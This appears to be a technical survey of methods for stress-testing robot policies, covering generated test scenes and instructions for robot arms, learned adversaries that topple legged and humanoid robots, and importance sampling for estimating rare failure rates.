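The intended accident happened in 65% of rollouts with OpenVLA and 95.5% with π0.5, and the other four VLAs fell in between. Accidents that take a single moment, such as a collision, were the easiest to cause, while those that need one event to follow another happened in 66% of rollouts on average. Most accidents occurred while the robot was engaged with the task, and in some scenes it went for the added object instead of the one it was supposed to handle. π0.5 is a more capable policy than OpenVLA but had more accidents, perhaps because a policy that reliably reaches for the right place also reliably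 hits whatever is in the way. The program had already moved each object to cause an accident, so these percentages are not estimates of how often accidents would happen in a home.

Despite its similar name, *RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tests 13 vision-language models on questions about images, without running a robot. It changes the images and questions, mostly in deliberately misleading ways. Its most relevant result here is the baseline accuracy, which averaged 67% on unaltered images of scenes such as driving, grasping and everyday activities. Testers use models of this kind to propose scenes from pictures, so they should expect some misreadings.

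Newer systems generate whole scenes from text. In *SceneSmith* (2026), a language model receives a task such as "pick a fruit and place it on a plate" and works out what the task implies, including the type of room needed. It then writes several descriptions of rooms that contain the required objects, plus others for variety. SceneSmith builds each room in simulation, a policy attempts the task, and a program that can query the simulator and inspect images decides whether it succeeded. *RoboLab* (2026) uses a language model to plan where objects go in a structured format, and then generates the code that defines the task.

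*SimFoundry* (2026) starts from a video of a real place rather than a text prompt. It rebuilds the scene in simulation, then varies the scene, the objects and the task while keeping the objects usable in the same ways. Across seven tasks and five policy architectures, success rates in simulation had an average correlation of 0.91 with those on real robots. This is encouraging for ranking policies, but simulated and real success rates can agree even when different scenes cause the failures.

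### One generated scene and its checks

For the instruction "put the mug on the shelf", a language model might write a scene set in a small kitchen after breakfast, with the mug next to a cereal bowl, a tall spoon standing in a jam jar, and several glasses already on the shelf. The scene has to pass several checks before a failure in it can count against the policy.

Language models are not precise with coordinates, so the objects they place can overlap. Suppose the model puts the centre of a mug 8 cm from the centre of a bowl. The mug has a radius of 4 cm and the bowl has a radius of 7 cm, so the centres must be at least 11 cm apart. A geometric solver can move the mug 3 cm and leave everything else alone. Zhao and colleagues use a solver that makes the smallest change that satisfies a list of constraints. It can also keep the mug close enough to count as "next to the bowl". RoboLab's pipeline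 checks the plan with a geometric solver and a physics simulation, and revises the plan if a check fails.

The tester checks that the scene is physically stable by running the simulation for a few seconds with the robot switched off. Otherwise, a spoon might tip over a jam jar at the start of a rollout, and the failure oracle might count that as the robot's failure. The check also catches some geometric errors, because a slight overlap between two objects can make the simulator push them apart violently.

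The task must be unfinished at the start and possible to complete. The mug must not already be on the shelf, and SceneSmith's prompts call for object positions that leave the task unfinished. The glasses may also leave too little room for the robot's fingers. If the gap between them is 9 cm, the mug fits, but the mug with a 1.5 cm finger on either side needs 11 cm. This scene would pass both earlier checks, but a robot that holds the mug by its sides could not complete the task without moving a glass.

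The tester can look for such problems by running a scripted controller, as Kim did, or by letting a person steer the simulated robot. One success proves that the task is possible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it is impossible, since human experts completed only 76% of the rollouts in RoboDojo. RedVLA checks that the task is feasible when it first places the added object. During the search, it assumes that moving only that object keeps the task possible, and checks the new position for overlaps and collapsing scenes.

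A language model can make an instruction ambiguous by rewording it or by adding objects to the scene. For example, if the model adds a second mug, "the mug" could mean either one. In their search with π0.5, Watts and Cui found 23 sets of wordings whose success rates differed significantly, and removed 8 of them by hand because the less successful wording could have referred to more than one object in the scene. Without this check, a tester would report some of the robot's reasonable guesses as failures.

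The success predicate needs the same care. RoboLab's pipeline validates the syntax of generated task code and the objects it names, but these checks would miss a predicate that accepts the wrong mug. Song and colleagues audited published benchmarks by looking for states where the instruction and the predicate conflict. This audit would suit generated tasks even better, since nobody has used their predicates before.

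### Impossible tests that look like failures

Impossible tests, like a judge's false alarms, make up more of the reported failures as policies improve. Let $z$ be the share of generated tests that are impossible, and $f$ the policy's failure rate on the possible ones. Every impossible test ends in failure, so the share of failures that come from impossible tests is

$$\frac{z}{z + (1-z)f}$$

If 5% of tests are impossible and the policy fails half of the rest, about 10% of the failures are spurious. If the policy fails only 1% of the rest, 84% are spurious. A loop like that of Karnik and colleagues could raise this share, because it feeds failed instructions back into the prompt and the language model may learn to write impossible ones.

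The scores in Q-DIG and in Zhao and colleagues' method avoid the problem by giving no credit to a test that always fails. Zhao and colleagues' method sets a scene's failure rate to zero if all four rollouts fail. This rule takes little compute, but it also discards real failures. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time in a reasonable scene, there is a 66% chance that it fails all four rollouts and the scene gets no credit.

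In Srikanth and colleagues' physical trials, for example, one generated instruction for pushing a Coke can failed in all 10 attempts on the real arm, though it had succeeded in 4 of 10 simulated rollouts. After the policy was fine-tuned on other generated instructions, the arm succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. The instruction was therefore possible to carry out, but a search run on the physical robot before fine-tuning would have given it a score of zero.

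Q-DIG's score also suits common failures better than rare ones. "Switch on the hot plate", which worked 2% of the time for π0.5, would score 0.08, while an instruction that works half the time scores 1. Yet an unusual phrase that almost always fails is a likely source of rare failures in use. For a policy that is already reliable, testers would do better to use another method, such as a scripted controller, to confirm that each test can be passed, and then score the test by the policy's failure rate.

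### Repeated ideas and ordinary speech

Language models often repeat the same few ideas. Of the ten generated Coke can instructions that Karnik and colleagues print, seven begin by sending the robot to the table ("Approach the table", "Navigate to the table"). A person beside a robot arm already at the table would be unlikely to say this. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) reports that searches for prompts that make chatbots misbehave also often narrow to a small family of prompts.

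Dividing the archive by style reduces repetition but, as in any quality-diversity search, the program can miss a style that nobody listed, even one that users often adopt. The same would apply to generated rooms: if the tester asks for variety only in room type and clutter, the model may produce a hundred different kitchens in which every shelf is at the same height.

Realism is harder to judge than variety. Srikanth and colleagues asked 40 people to rank instructions by how human they seemed, and Q-DIG's had the best average rank, 1.67 out of 3, ahead of rephrasing at 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming at 2.24. Models wrote all the ranked instructions, so even Q-DIG's may be quite different from how people talk.

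Watts and Cui compared requests written by a language model with requests written by people. They showed people videos of 12 simulated tasks and asked how they would request each task from a child, an adult and a robot. The 37 responses, from people aged 11 to 85, yielded 392 phrases, and Watts and Cui left the typing errors in. They gave these phrases, and two sets from a language model, to a version of π0 that had already trained on rephrased instructions.

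| Source of the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original benchmark wording | 36.1% |
| Model, asked for natural requests | 26.0% |
| Model, asked for convoluted requests | 24.5% |
| People | 23.0% |

The figure for the original wording rests on only one phrase per task, and the three lower figures are close together. Still, ordinary requests from people were at least as hard for the robot as sentences a model had deliberately made convoluted. A tester who relied on the model's natural requests would have slightly overestimated how well the robot handles requests from users. The respondents were acquaintances of Watts and Cui, so they don't represent all households. But collecting their phrases took little more than a survey, so at least for instructions, it is practical for testers to ask people as well as models.

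Generated tests also don't show how often the situations they contain occur in real use. OpenVLA succeeded 31% of the time in Karnik and colleagues' test, but the prompt asked for difficult instructions, and a milder one would probably have given a higher rate. Half of a model's kitchens might contain a full shelf because of how people write about kitchens, or because the prompt included the word "cluttered", whether or not half of real kitchens have one.

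## Searching for the pushes and commands that make legged robots and humanoids fall

Falsification tools work best when the requirement is an exact formula and the inputs are a few signals with known limits. Walking robots fit this description much better than arms that handle mugs, because a fall is easy to define. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) simulate a four-legged robot and count a fall when the contact force on its body exceeds 1 newton, or when the body rolls more than 0.8 radians (46 degrees) or pitches more than 1 radian (57 degrees). The distance to each limit gives a robustness value that can guide a search.

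The disturbances have physical limits too. A passer-by can shove only with limited force, a joystick can command only up to a set speed, an orientation sensor has measurable errors, and stairs come in a narrow range of heights. A tester can describe each of these as a number with a range, which isn't possible for the wording of an instruction.

Simulation is also much faster. Most walking policies are small networks that don't process camera images, so one graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid controller with 4,096 simulated robots on a single card. At that scale, the 30,000 rollouts needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 take eight batches.

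### A second policy that learns to cause falls

Even so, random pushes can miss the weaknesses of a good controller. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second policy, the adversary, to make a four-legged robot fail. The adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy, and at every time step it chooses a disturbance within fixed bounds. Its reward at each step is

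$$r_t = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\!\left(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1,\ 0\right)$$

The first term subtracts a point from the adversary's score for every step before the robot fails, so quick falls score best. The other terms guide the adversary before it has caused any falls. $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, and $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the body's roll and pitch speeds. The last term grows when a motor's torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit $\tau_{\lim,j}$.

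Adaptive stress testing also trains an adversary, but its reward favours likely disturbances. Shi and colleagues' reward has no such term, so their adversary searches for any failure within its bounds. The realism of its disturbances depends on those bounds and on a penalty for abrupt changes. Without the penalty, the adversary jumped back and forth between its largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors seldom do. The penalty is the product of the norms of the adversary network's layers. Keeping this product small limits how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly.

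Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler "zero-sum" design, in which the adversary's reward is the walking policy's reward with the sign reversed. This adversary never made the robot fall. The walking policy's reward is zero after a fall, but a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary scored better by making the robot walk badly than by knocking it over. When they instead removed some of the guiding terms from the reward they designed for the adversary, it still learned to cause falls, but it needed 650 or 720 training rounds, compared with 240 for the full version.

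### Small pushes at the right moments

A sequence of small pushes can topple a robot that would survive any one of them. Suppose a walking robot sways from side to side, and the strongest permitted push adds 0.05 metres per second to the sway if it is timed to match. Between pushes the controller removes 20% of the sway, and the robot falls if the sway reaches 0.24 metres per second. Well-timed pushes raise the sway to 0.05, 0.09, 0.122 and so on, and the fifteenth takes it past the limit. A single push would have to be almost five times as strong to make the robot fall.

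If each push arrives in or out of step with the robot's sway at random, the robot can fall only after at least eleven pushes in a row have reinforced the same sway. Any given eleven pushes have about a one in 1,000 chance of doing this. A tester who applies only one push per rollout will never find this failure.

Shi and colleagues compared standard random push tests with a learned adversary on a simulated ANYmal robot walking forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The robot used a simple policy without terrain sensing, and pushes could reach 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The four standard tests were a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, the strongest allowed pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same force limit, made the robot fall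 every time.

A push of 100 newtons is about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot. The standard tests allowed pushes just as strong, so the adversary's advantage came from choosing the direction and timing in response to the robot's movements. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a fall rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, but only for pushes drawn the way those tests drew them.

People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. They could push it and change its commanded sideways speed and turning rate. Three succeeded, and their robots survived on average for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. For a fair comparison, Shi and colleagues limited the adversary to five changes per second and withheld the joint readings, which the volunteers couldn't see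 either. The robots it attacked lasted 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes of push. Experienced testers might do better than the volunteers, since five minutes is a short time to learn how a controller behaves.

### An attack on a proven controller

Shi and colleagues' harder target was a policy that had guided robots through caves and snow. The winning team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, and its operators had seen few failures. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance.

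| Disturbance | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forward or sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° |
| Unseen force on the feet | 15 N |

(The first two rows count as one kind, the commands.) No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in 0.02 seconds, so a disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to build up to full strength.

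None of the three kinds of disturbance could topple the robot alone within these limits, but any two together could. The controller would have passed a test that applied only one kind at a time, as many push tests do.

Forces on the feet are hard to reproduce outside simulation, so the physical test used only commands and orientation errors, on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, and the team stopped the physical trial before the robot hit the floor. With the errors scaled down to at most 2°, it stayed up in both. The agreement is good, but the test covered only one controller on one surface.

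The errors were plausible in size. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's own orientation estimate with a motion-capture system while it crossed an ordinary indoor floor, and the difference peaked at almost 3°. They conclude that the risk of meeting such failures in operation is "non-negligible". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the controller had little margin against errors of a realistic size if they arrived in a harmful sequence together with harmful commands. Real sensor errors aren't timed to make the robot fall, and nobody measured how often a harmful sequence occurs by chance.

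In simulation, an adversary that also received the terrain heights learned to adapt its attacks to them. On stairs, it first turned the robot into a vulnerable position at the edge and then made it fall, while on flat ground it attacked immediately. The same approach toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot whose conventional controller plans its movements with a physical model, so the weakness isn't limited to neural networks.

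Each adversary tends to settle on one way of causing a fall. To show this, Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy against pushes from roughly in front and behind, never from the side. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. Retraining against these attacks made the policy resist them, but a second adversary succeeded by pushing the robot to the right. Different reward weights led other adversaries to make the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a set of adversaries is not guaranteed to cover every weakness. They also did not attack the controller's 208 terrain-height readings, because they doubted that reinforcement learning could handle so many outputs.

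A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. The zero-sum adversary never caused a fall, but another adversary did. When a new adversary can't topple a retrained policy, the policy may be sturdier or the adversary may have trained badly, so a tester should try several versions of the adversary before drawing a conclusion.

### Attacking humanoids only when they are vulnerable

Later work has often used the adversary to train the policy as well as test it. Long and colleagues trained a four-legged robot's walking policy and a disturbance policy together as a zero-sum game, and reported better resistance to pushes. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' result, because an adversary that only makes a robot walk badly can be useful in training even if it is useless for finding falls.

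Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, applied the idea to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary can corrupt the robot's sensor readings and its map of the terrain, alter the actions that the policy sends, and change the strength of the motors. At each step it also decides whether to attack at all, and it maximises

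$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

where $\hat R$ rewards falls and unstable movement, $b_t$ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the price of one attacked step. Suppose a fall earns 50 points and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Attacking at each of 1,000 steps costs 100 points, so it isn't worthwhile, while 30 well-chosen steps cost only 3.

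A policy trained under constant attack learns to move defensively everywhere, even on a flat floor with nobody near. As a result, in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, such policies did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained on random disturbances. *HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with training for the worst case. It instead trains one humanoid policy to follow commands and another to recover from extreme situations, with a third policy that switches between them.

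Zhang and colleagues trained policies in three ways and tested each under random disturbances and under learned attacks, with the same limits on size.

| How the policy was trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

In the middle row, which matters most to a tester, a policy that passed 94% of random tests failed every time under attack. This repeats Shi and colleagues' finding on a humanoid. The 95.7% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished policy, and a policy that resists the adversary it trained with may still fail against a new one.

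Each policy made 20 attempts on each of five terrains on the physical G1. The policy trained on random disturbances completed 64 of its 100 attempts, and the one trained on selective attacks completed 90. The largest gain was on stairs, from 9 successes to 17. On grass, successes rose from 16 to 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

The timing of the adversary's attacks would show testers where to concentrate physical trials, even if they didn't intend to retrain the policy. The adversary barely attacked on flat ground and attacked more often on harder terrain. It also attacked more often during dances than during plain walking. In one simulated run, it did not attack until the robot began to climb a staircase, then caused a fall with a few attacks.

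Disturbances can also depend on the robot's state without being trained to make it fall. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a training method in which a neural network with random weights turns the robot's state into extra joint torques, with new weights drawn for every episode. The method was used to train TOCABI, a full-sized humanoid. It might also make a low-compute baseline for a search, in which a tester draws thousands of these random networks and keeps the ones that cause falls. A learned adversary should find failures that this baseline misses to justify the compute spent training it.

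### What a grid of pushes measures

Most papers on walking controllers still report results for a fixed set of disturbances. Banuş and colleagues pushed a simulated 15-kilogram Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in six directions (forward, backward, left, right, up and down) at ten strengths. Each push instantly changed the robot's velocity by 0.5 to 5 metres per second. They ran 100 rollouts for each of the 60 combinations and counted the robot as surviving if it didn't fall within 5.5 seconds.

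Their controller combines a learned policy with a conventional controller. The policy adjusts where the feet land, how hard they push against the ground and how fast the robot steps, and the conventional part computes the joint movements. The combined controller survived 77.3% of the pushes on average over three training runs, compared with 50.4% for a purely model-based controller and 54.0% for a policy that controls the joints directly.

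A grid like this takes little compute, is easy to repeat and is the same for every controller, which makes it better than a learned adversary for comparing designs. But its average depends heavily on which pushes the tester includes. Banuş and colleagues' controller survived every push up to 2 metres per second, so it would have scored 100% on a grid that stopped there, while its survival rate over the other 36 combinations averaged about 62%.

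Average survival can also fall while the robot gets better at withstanding pushes from one direction. Without the learned adjustment of foot placement, survival fell from 77.4% to 66.6%, but the robot withstood slightly stronger downward pushes. Someone choosing a robot to carry boxes, which load it from above, might care more about that than about the overall score.

Banuş and colleagues also trained their policy against pushes in the same six directions as the test, at up to 3 metres per second. The joint-level policy followed a published recipe that they did not tune for this grid, and they say it could do better if optimised for the same test. Neither the training nor the grid includes diagonal pushes. Each rollout contains only one push, on flat ground, so the grid would not reveal a weakness to a sequence of small pushes. Survival also does not show that the robot went back to walking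 at the commanded speed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDOFF*, repeatedly pushed a simulated G1 by changing its body's velocity every one to three seconds, by up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis. Every version of their controller stayed upright at four times that strength, so a test that stopped there could not have told them apart. At six times, the rate of staying upright ranged from 41% to 95% across versions. One version trained on pushes of that strength had a rate of only 66%, and its velocity error was 14% higher. Repeated pushes are closer to what Shi and colleagues' adversary exploited, but these arrive at random and don't respond to what the robot is doing.

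A tester can report the push at which performance drops to a set level instead of averaging over a grid. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the impulse (force multiplied by time) at which a humanoid still succeeds in 80% of trials, and its figure is 16.7% higher than the best competing method's. This number doesn't change when the tester adds stronger pushes to the list. But it describes pushes that cause failure one time in five, while a tester of home robots would need to find the pushes that cause failure something like one time in 10,000. The two limits can differ greatly, and a controller with a higher limit at one failure rate may have a lower limit at the other.

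Shi and colleagues' adversary can provide a similar measure for sequences. They trained it on many force limits, then lowered the limit until the walking policy survived. The smallest limit at which the robot still falls can be compared between policies, and it rose when they retrained a policy against the attacks. This comparison can mislead, because a policy will look sturdier if its adversary learned less.

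### When the humanoid uses its hands

A humanoid can fall in more ways when it carries a load, because the load shifts its centre of mass and an outstretched arm shifts it further. Testers have so far mostly varied these conditions in fixed steps. Lyu and colleagues pulled on the torso of a simulated G1 with forces of up to 60 newtons and loaded one hand with up to 40 newtons, then hung weights of 1 to 4 kilograms from one hand of the physical robot. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, applied 10 to 50 newtons to the hands while the robot walked at random speeds and moved its arms, and in separate tests pushed it with 250 newtons for 0.2 seconds.

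Both groups measured more than falls. Lyu and colleagues recorded errors in walking speed, sideways drift and unwanted turning. Their comparison policy leaned towards the loaded hand and drifted further sideways as the load grew, so a robot using it may stay upright but walk into a door frame. Dong and colleagues measured how far the arm joints strayed from their target movements, since large errors could make a robot spill a full cup.

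Lyu and colleagues' improved policy, which receives a running estimate of the outside force, drifted less. They acknowledge that the estimate lags behind sudden changes. This is partly because a filter removes most variation faster than once per second. Steady forces are the easiest case for such a design. An adversary that could switch the force quickly would probably target the moments when the estimate is wrong, and a sweep of constant forces can't test this.

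Yang and colleagues' simulated manipulation tests show that a fall detector misses many failures. They ran each of five tasks 500 times, adding the position error they had measured in the robot's vision system. The table gives the percentage of trials that succeeded at each stage and all earlier ones.

| Task | Grasped | Carried | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 | – | 99.8 |
| Pick and place with both hands | 100 | – | 100 |
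| Hand an object from one hand to the other | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Squat and pick up | 95.6 | 71.0 | 67.2 |
| Pick up, walk and place | 99.8 | 72.4 | 72.2 |

The robot never fell in these 2,500 trials, yet it failed 416 tasks. An adversary rewarded only for falls would have received no reward in them. The simulator attached objects to the gripper once they were within its jaws, so no mug could slip. Physical grasps would probably add failures.

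Contact is as hard to judge for humanoids as it is for arms, and a humanoid may also lean on a kitchen counter to steady itself. Yang and colleagues' training rewards don't penalise the robot for being off balance over its feet while a wall or table supports it. A fall detector from a walking study would need the same exception, and would also need to distinguish a hand bracing against the counter from one sweeping a glass off it.

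Grids also grow quickly when the robot is using its hands. Ten loads, ten arm positions, ten push directions, ten push strengths and ten moments in the stride make 100,000 combinations. At 100 rollouts each, that is ten million rollouts, or about 2,400 batches of 4,096 robots, compared with two batches for Banuş and colleagues' grid. A learned adversary becomes more attractive because it doesn't have to visit every combination. However, if a VLA controls the hands, the simulator has to render camera images again and loses most of the speed that made walking easy to test.

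Falls also differ in how much damage they do. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a controller for the G1 that predicts a fall and then shields the robot, for example by bracing with its elbows. Its predictor raised no false alarms in controlled push tests, but the team had to retrain it for a different walking style. With that style, the protective movements halved the largest contact force. A search could reward the adversary for causing a large contact force instead of for any fall.

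## Estimating how often a policy fails with importance sampling

A search can find that a humanoid falls on stairs without measuring how often this would happen. Random testing measures the failure rate directly, but it takes about 100 failures to get within roughly 10% of the true value. For a policy that fails once in 10,000 attempts, that means about a million rollouts. Importance sampling can need far fewer, because it tests failure-prone scenarios more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

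Suppose one mug in a thousand is wet, and a tester uses wet mugs in 500 of 1,000 rollouts. The policy drops 50 of them and none of the dry ones. The importance weight of a wet rollout is its nominal probability divided by its proposal probability, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The 50 drops then add up to 0.1 weighted failures over 1,000 rollouts, for an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. Random testing would need about 500,000 rollouts to produce 50 drops.

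A dry rollout has a weight of 1.998, so one dropped dry mug, or one false alarm from the failure oracle on a dry rollout, would raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to about one in 480. By the rule of three, 500 successes with dry mugs rule out only failure rates above 0.6%, so the estimate of one in 10,000 depends on the tester being right that nearly all failures involve wet mugs.

### The estimator and the ideal proposal

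Let $p(x)$ be the nominal distribution, $q(x)$ the proposal distribution, and $I(x)$ a function that equals 1 if scenario $x$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int I(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The second integral is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore draw $N$ scenarios from $q$, run them and compute

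$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each term has expected value $P_{\text{fail}}$, so the estimator is unbiased as long as $q(x) > 0$ for every failing scenario that can occur in use. Otherwise the second integral omits some failures, and the estimate is too low on average.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\int I(x)\,\frac{p(x)^2}{q(x)}\,dx - P_{\text{fail}}^2\right)$$

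The variance of the importance sampling estimate falls to zero for the proposal $q^*(x) = I(x)\,p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$, which draws only failing scenarios, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single rollout would give $P_{\text{fail}}$ exactly. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) points out that nobody can compute this proposal without already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$. Testers can still try to approximate it.

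When a policy acts partly at random, the ideal proposal is instead proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability that the policy fails in scenario $x$ (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*). A scenario where the policy always fails should get ten times the boost of one where it fails 1% of the time, not a hundred times.

### A worked example

Suppose the disturbance in each rollout is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the robot fails whenever the number exceeds 4. The failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$ is then 3.2 in 100,000. The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by the true value. For random testing with $N$ rollouts, it is $\sqrt{(1-P_{\text{fail}})/(N P_{\text{fail}})}$, so a relative error of 10% takes about 3.2 million rollouts.

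Now let the tester draw disturbances from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same variance. Half the rollouts fail, and the weight is $w(x) = e^{8-4x}$, which is 0.00034 at 4 and 0.000006 at 5. The integral in the variance formula is

$$\int_4^\infty w(x)\,p(x)\,dx = e^{16}\,P(X>8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

This is 5.5 times $P_{\text{fail}}^2$. Subtracting 1 and dividing by $0.1^2$ gives about 450 rollouts, a saving of a factor of 7,000.

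The saving depends on where the proposal has its centre.

| Centre of the proposal | Rollouts that fail | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |

In use, about 99% of failures would have a disturbance between 4 and 5. A proposal centred at 8 rarely draws these failures, and each one it does draw gets a large weight. A search that only maximises the number or severity of failures therefore produces a poor proposal.

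The proposal can also be too narrow. With its centre at 4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, it draws very large disturbances much less often than they occur in use, so the weights grow without limit as disturbances get larger, and the estimate has infinite variance. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) describes infinite variance as the main danger of importance sampling, which can otherwise make an intractable problem easy.

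### Learning a proposal

The cross-entropy method can learn a proposal if it weights the scenarios it keeps. In each round, the program chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i} w(x_i)\,\log q_\theta(x_i)$$

where the sum covers the kept scenarios. For a normal distribution, this means taking their weighted mean and standard deviation. In the mug task, the weights stop the drift towards ever greasier mugs, and the search settles at a friction of about 0.53 and a position 5.4 cm out, close to the most likely failure.

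One normal distribution cannot fit the failures of a robot that may fall left or right. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses several proposals, trained together. Each rollout updates only the proposal most likely to have produced it, so the proposals come to cover different failures. The weight is $p(x)$ divided by the average density of all the proposals, and it stays moderate as long as one of them covers the scenario.

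Their test case was a simulated pendulum whose controller lets it fall about twice in 100,000 rollouts under random torques. Each method had 50,000 rollouts, in which random testing finds one failure on average. They repeated each experiment ten times, and the average error was 103% for random testing, 51% for their better method with one proposal, 10% with two and 14% with four.

These proposals choose a disturbance at every time step, using the current state of the simulation. In an importance weight, the simulator's own probabilities cancel, leaving

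$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state. Unlike an adversary in adaptive stress testing, a proposal should produce all failures in proportion to their likelihood.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer improved on this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Their program, SPAIS, keeps a set of rollouts, replaces some of them with newly drawn ones that better match the distribution of failures, and refits a neural network to the set. It blurs the boundary between success and failure so that near misses also count, which lets it learn before it finds failures. The table gives the average error after 50,000 rollouts. PG-AIS is the better method from the work by Corso, Kim and colleagues.

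| System | Failures per 100,000 | Random testing | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

SPAIS did best on every system, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Random testing finds about three failures in each of the crosswalk and F-16 systems, so its average error should be about 45% on both. The measured errors were 28% and 74%, which shows that results from ten trials are noisy. The pendulum result for PG-AIS is close to the 51% that Corso, Kim and colleagues got with one proposal, so the comparison probably didn't use the two-proposal version.

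None of these systems manipulates objects, and each has at most six disturbance values per step. Corso, Kim and colleagues report that their own methods fail when there are many disturbance values. At a minute per rollout, 50,000 rollouts would also take about five weeks.

Uesato and colleagues built their proposal distribution from data that developers already have. They tested a simulated humanoid that fell from a standing start only once in 110,000 rollouts, too rarely to train a failure predictor on its own falls, so they trained the predictor on rollouts of earlier versions of the same policy, which fell more often. Their program draws a starting pose from the nominal distribution $p(x)$, keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f$ is now the predictor's estimate, and runs only the poses it keeps. The tester needs a way to draw from $p(x)$ but doesn't need a formula for it.

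A related search always ran the pose with the highest predicted risk in a random batch, and found its first fall after a median of 33 rollouts. The approach assumes that earlier versions fail in similar ways to the final one. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) also uses a fast model to choose what to run, and aims for hundreds of simulator runs instead of thousands. Only methods that need so few runs are likely to suit VLAs.

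### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the robot in the worked example also fails when the disturbance falls below −3.5. The true failure rate is then about 26 in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know this and centres the proposal at 4 will still get an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000 after 450 rollouts, less than an eighth of the true rate, with an apparent error of 10%.

The estimator is still unbiased, but this doesn't help in practice because the proposal draws a disturbance below −3.5 only about three times in 100 trillion rollouts, and each one would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that in cases like this the estimate settles on the probability of the region the proposal covers, while the measured error stays small.

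The same thing happens with learned proposals. With a single proposal on the pendulum, PG-AIS found falls to one side only and reported about half the true rate, and its estimates varied by only about two percentage points between repeats. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) explains that the cross-entropy method can overlook one of three failure regions even with two variables.

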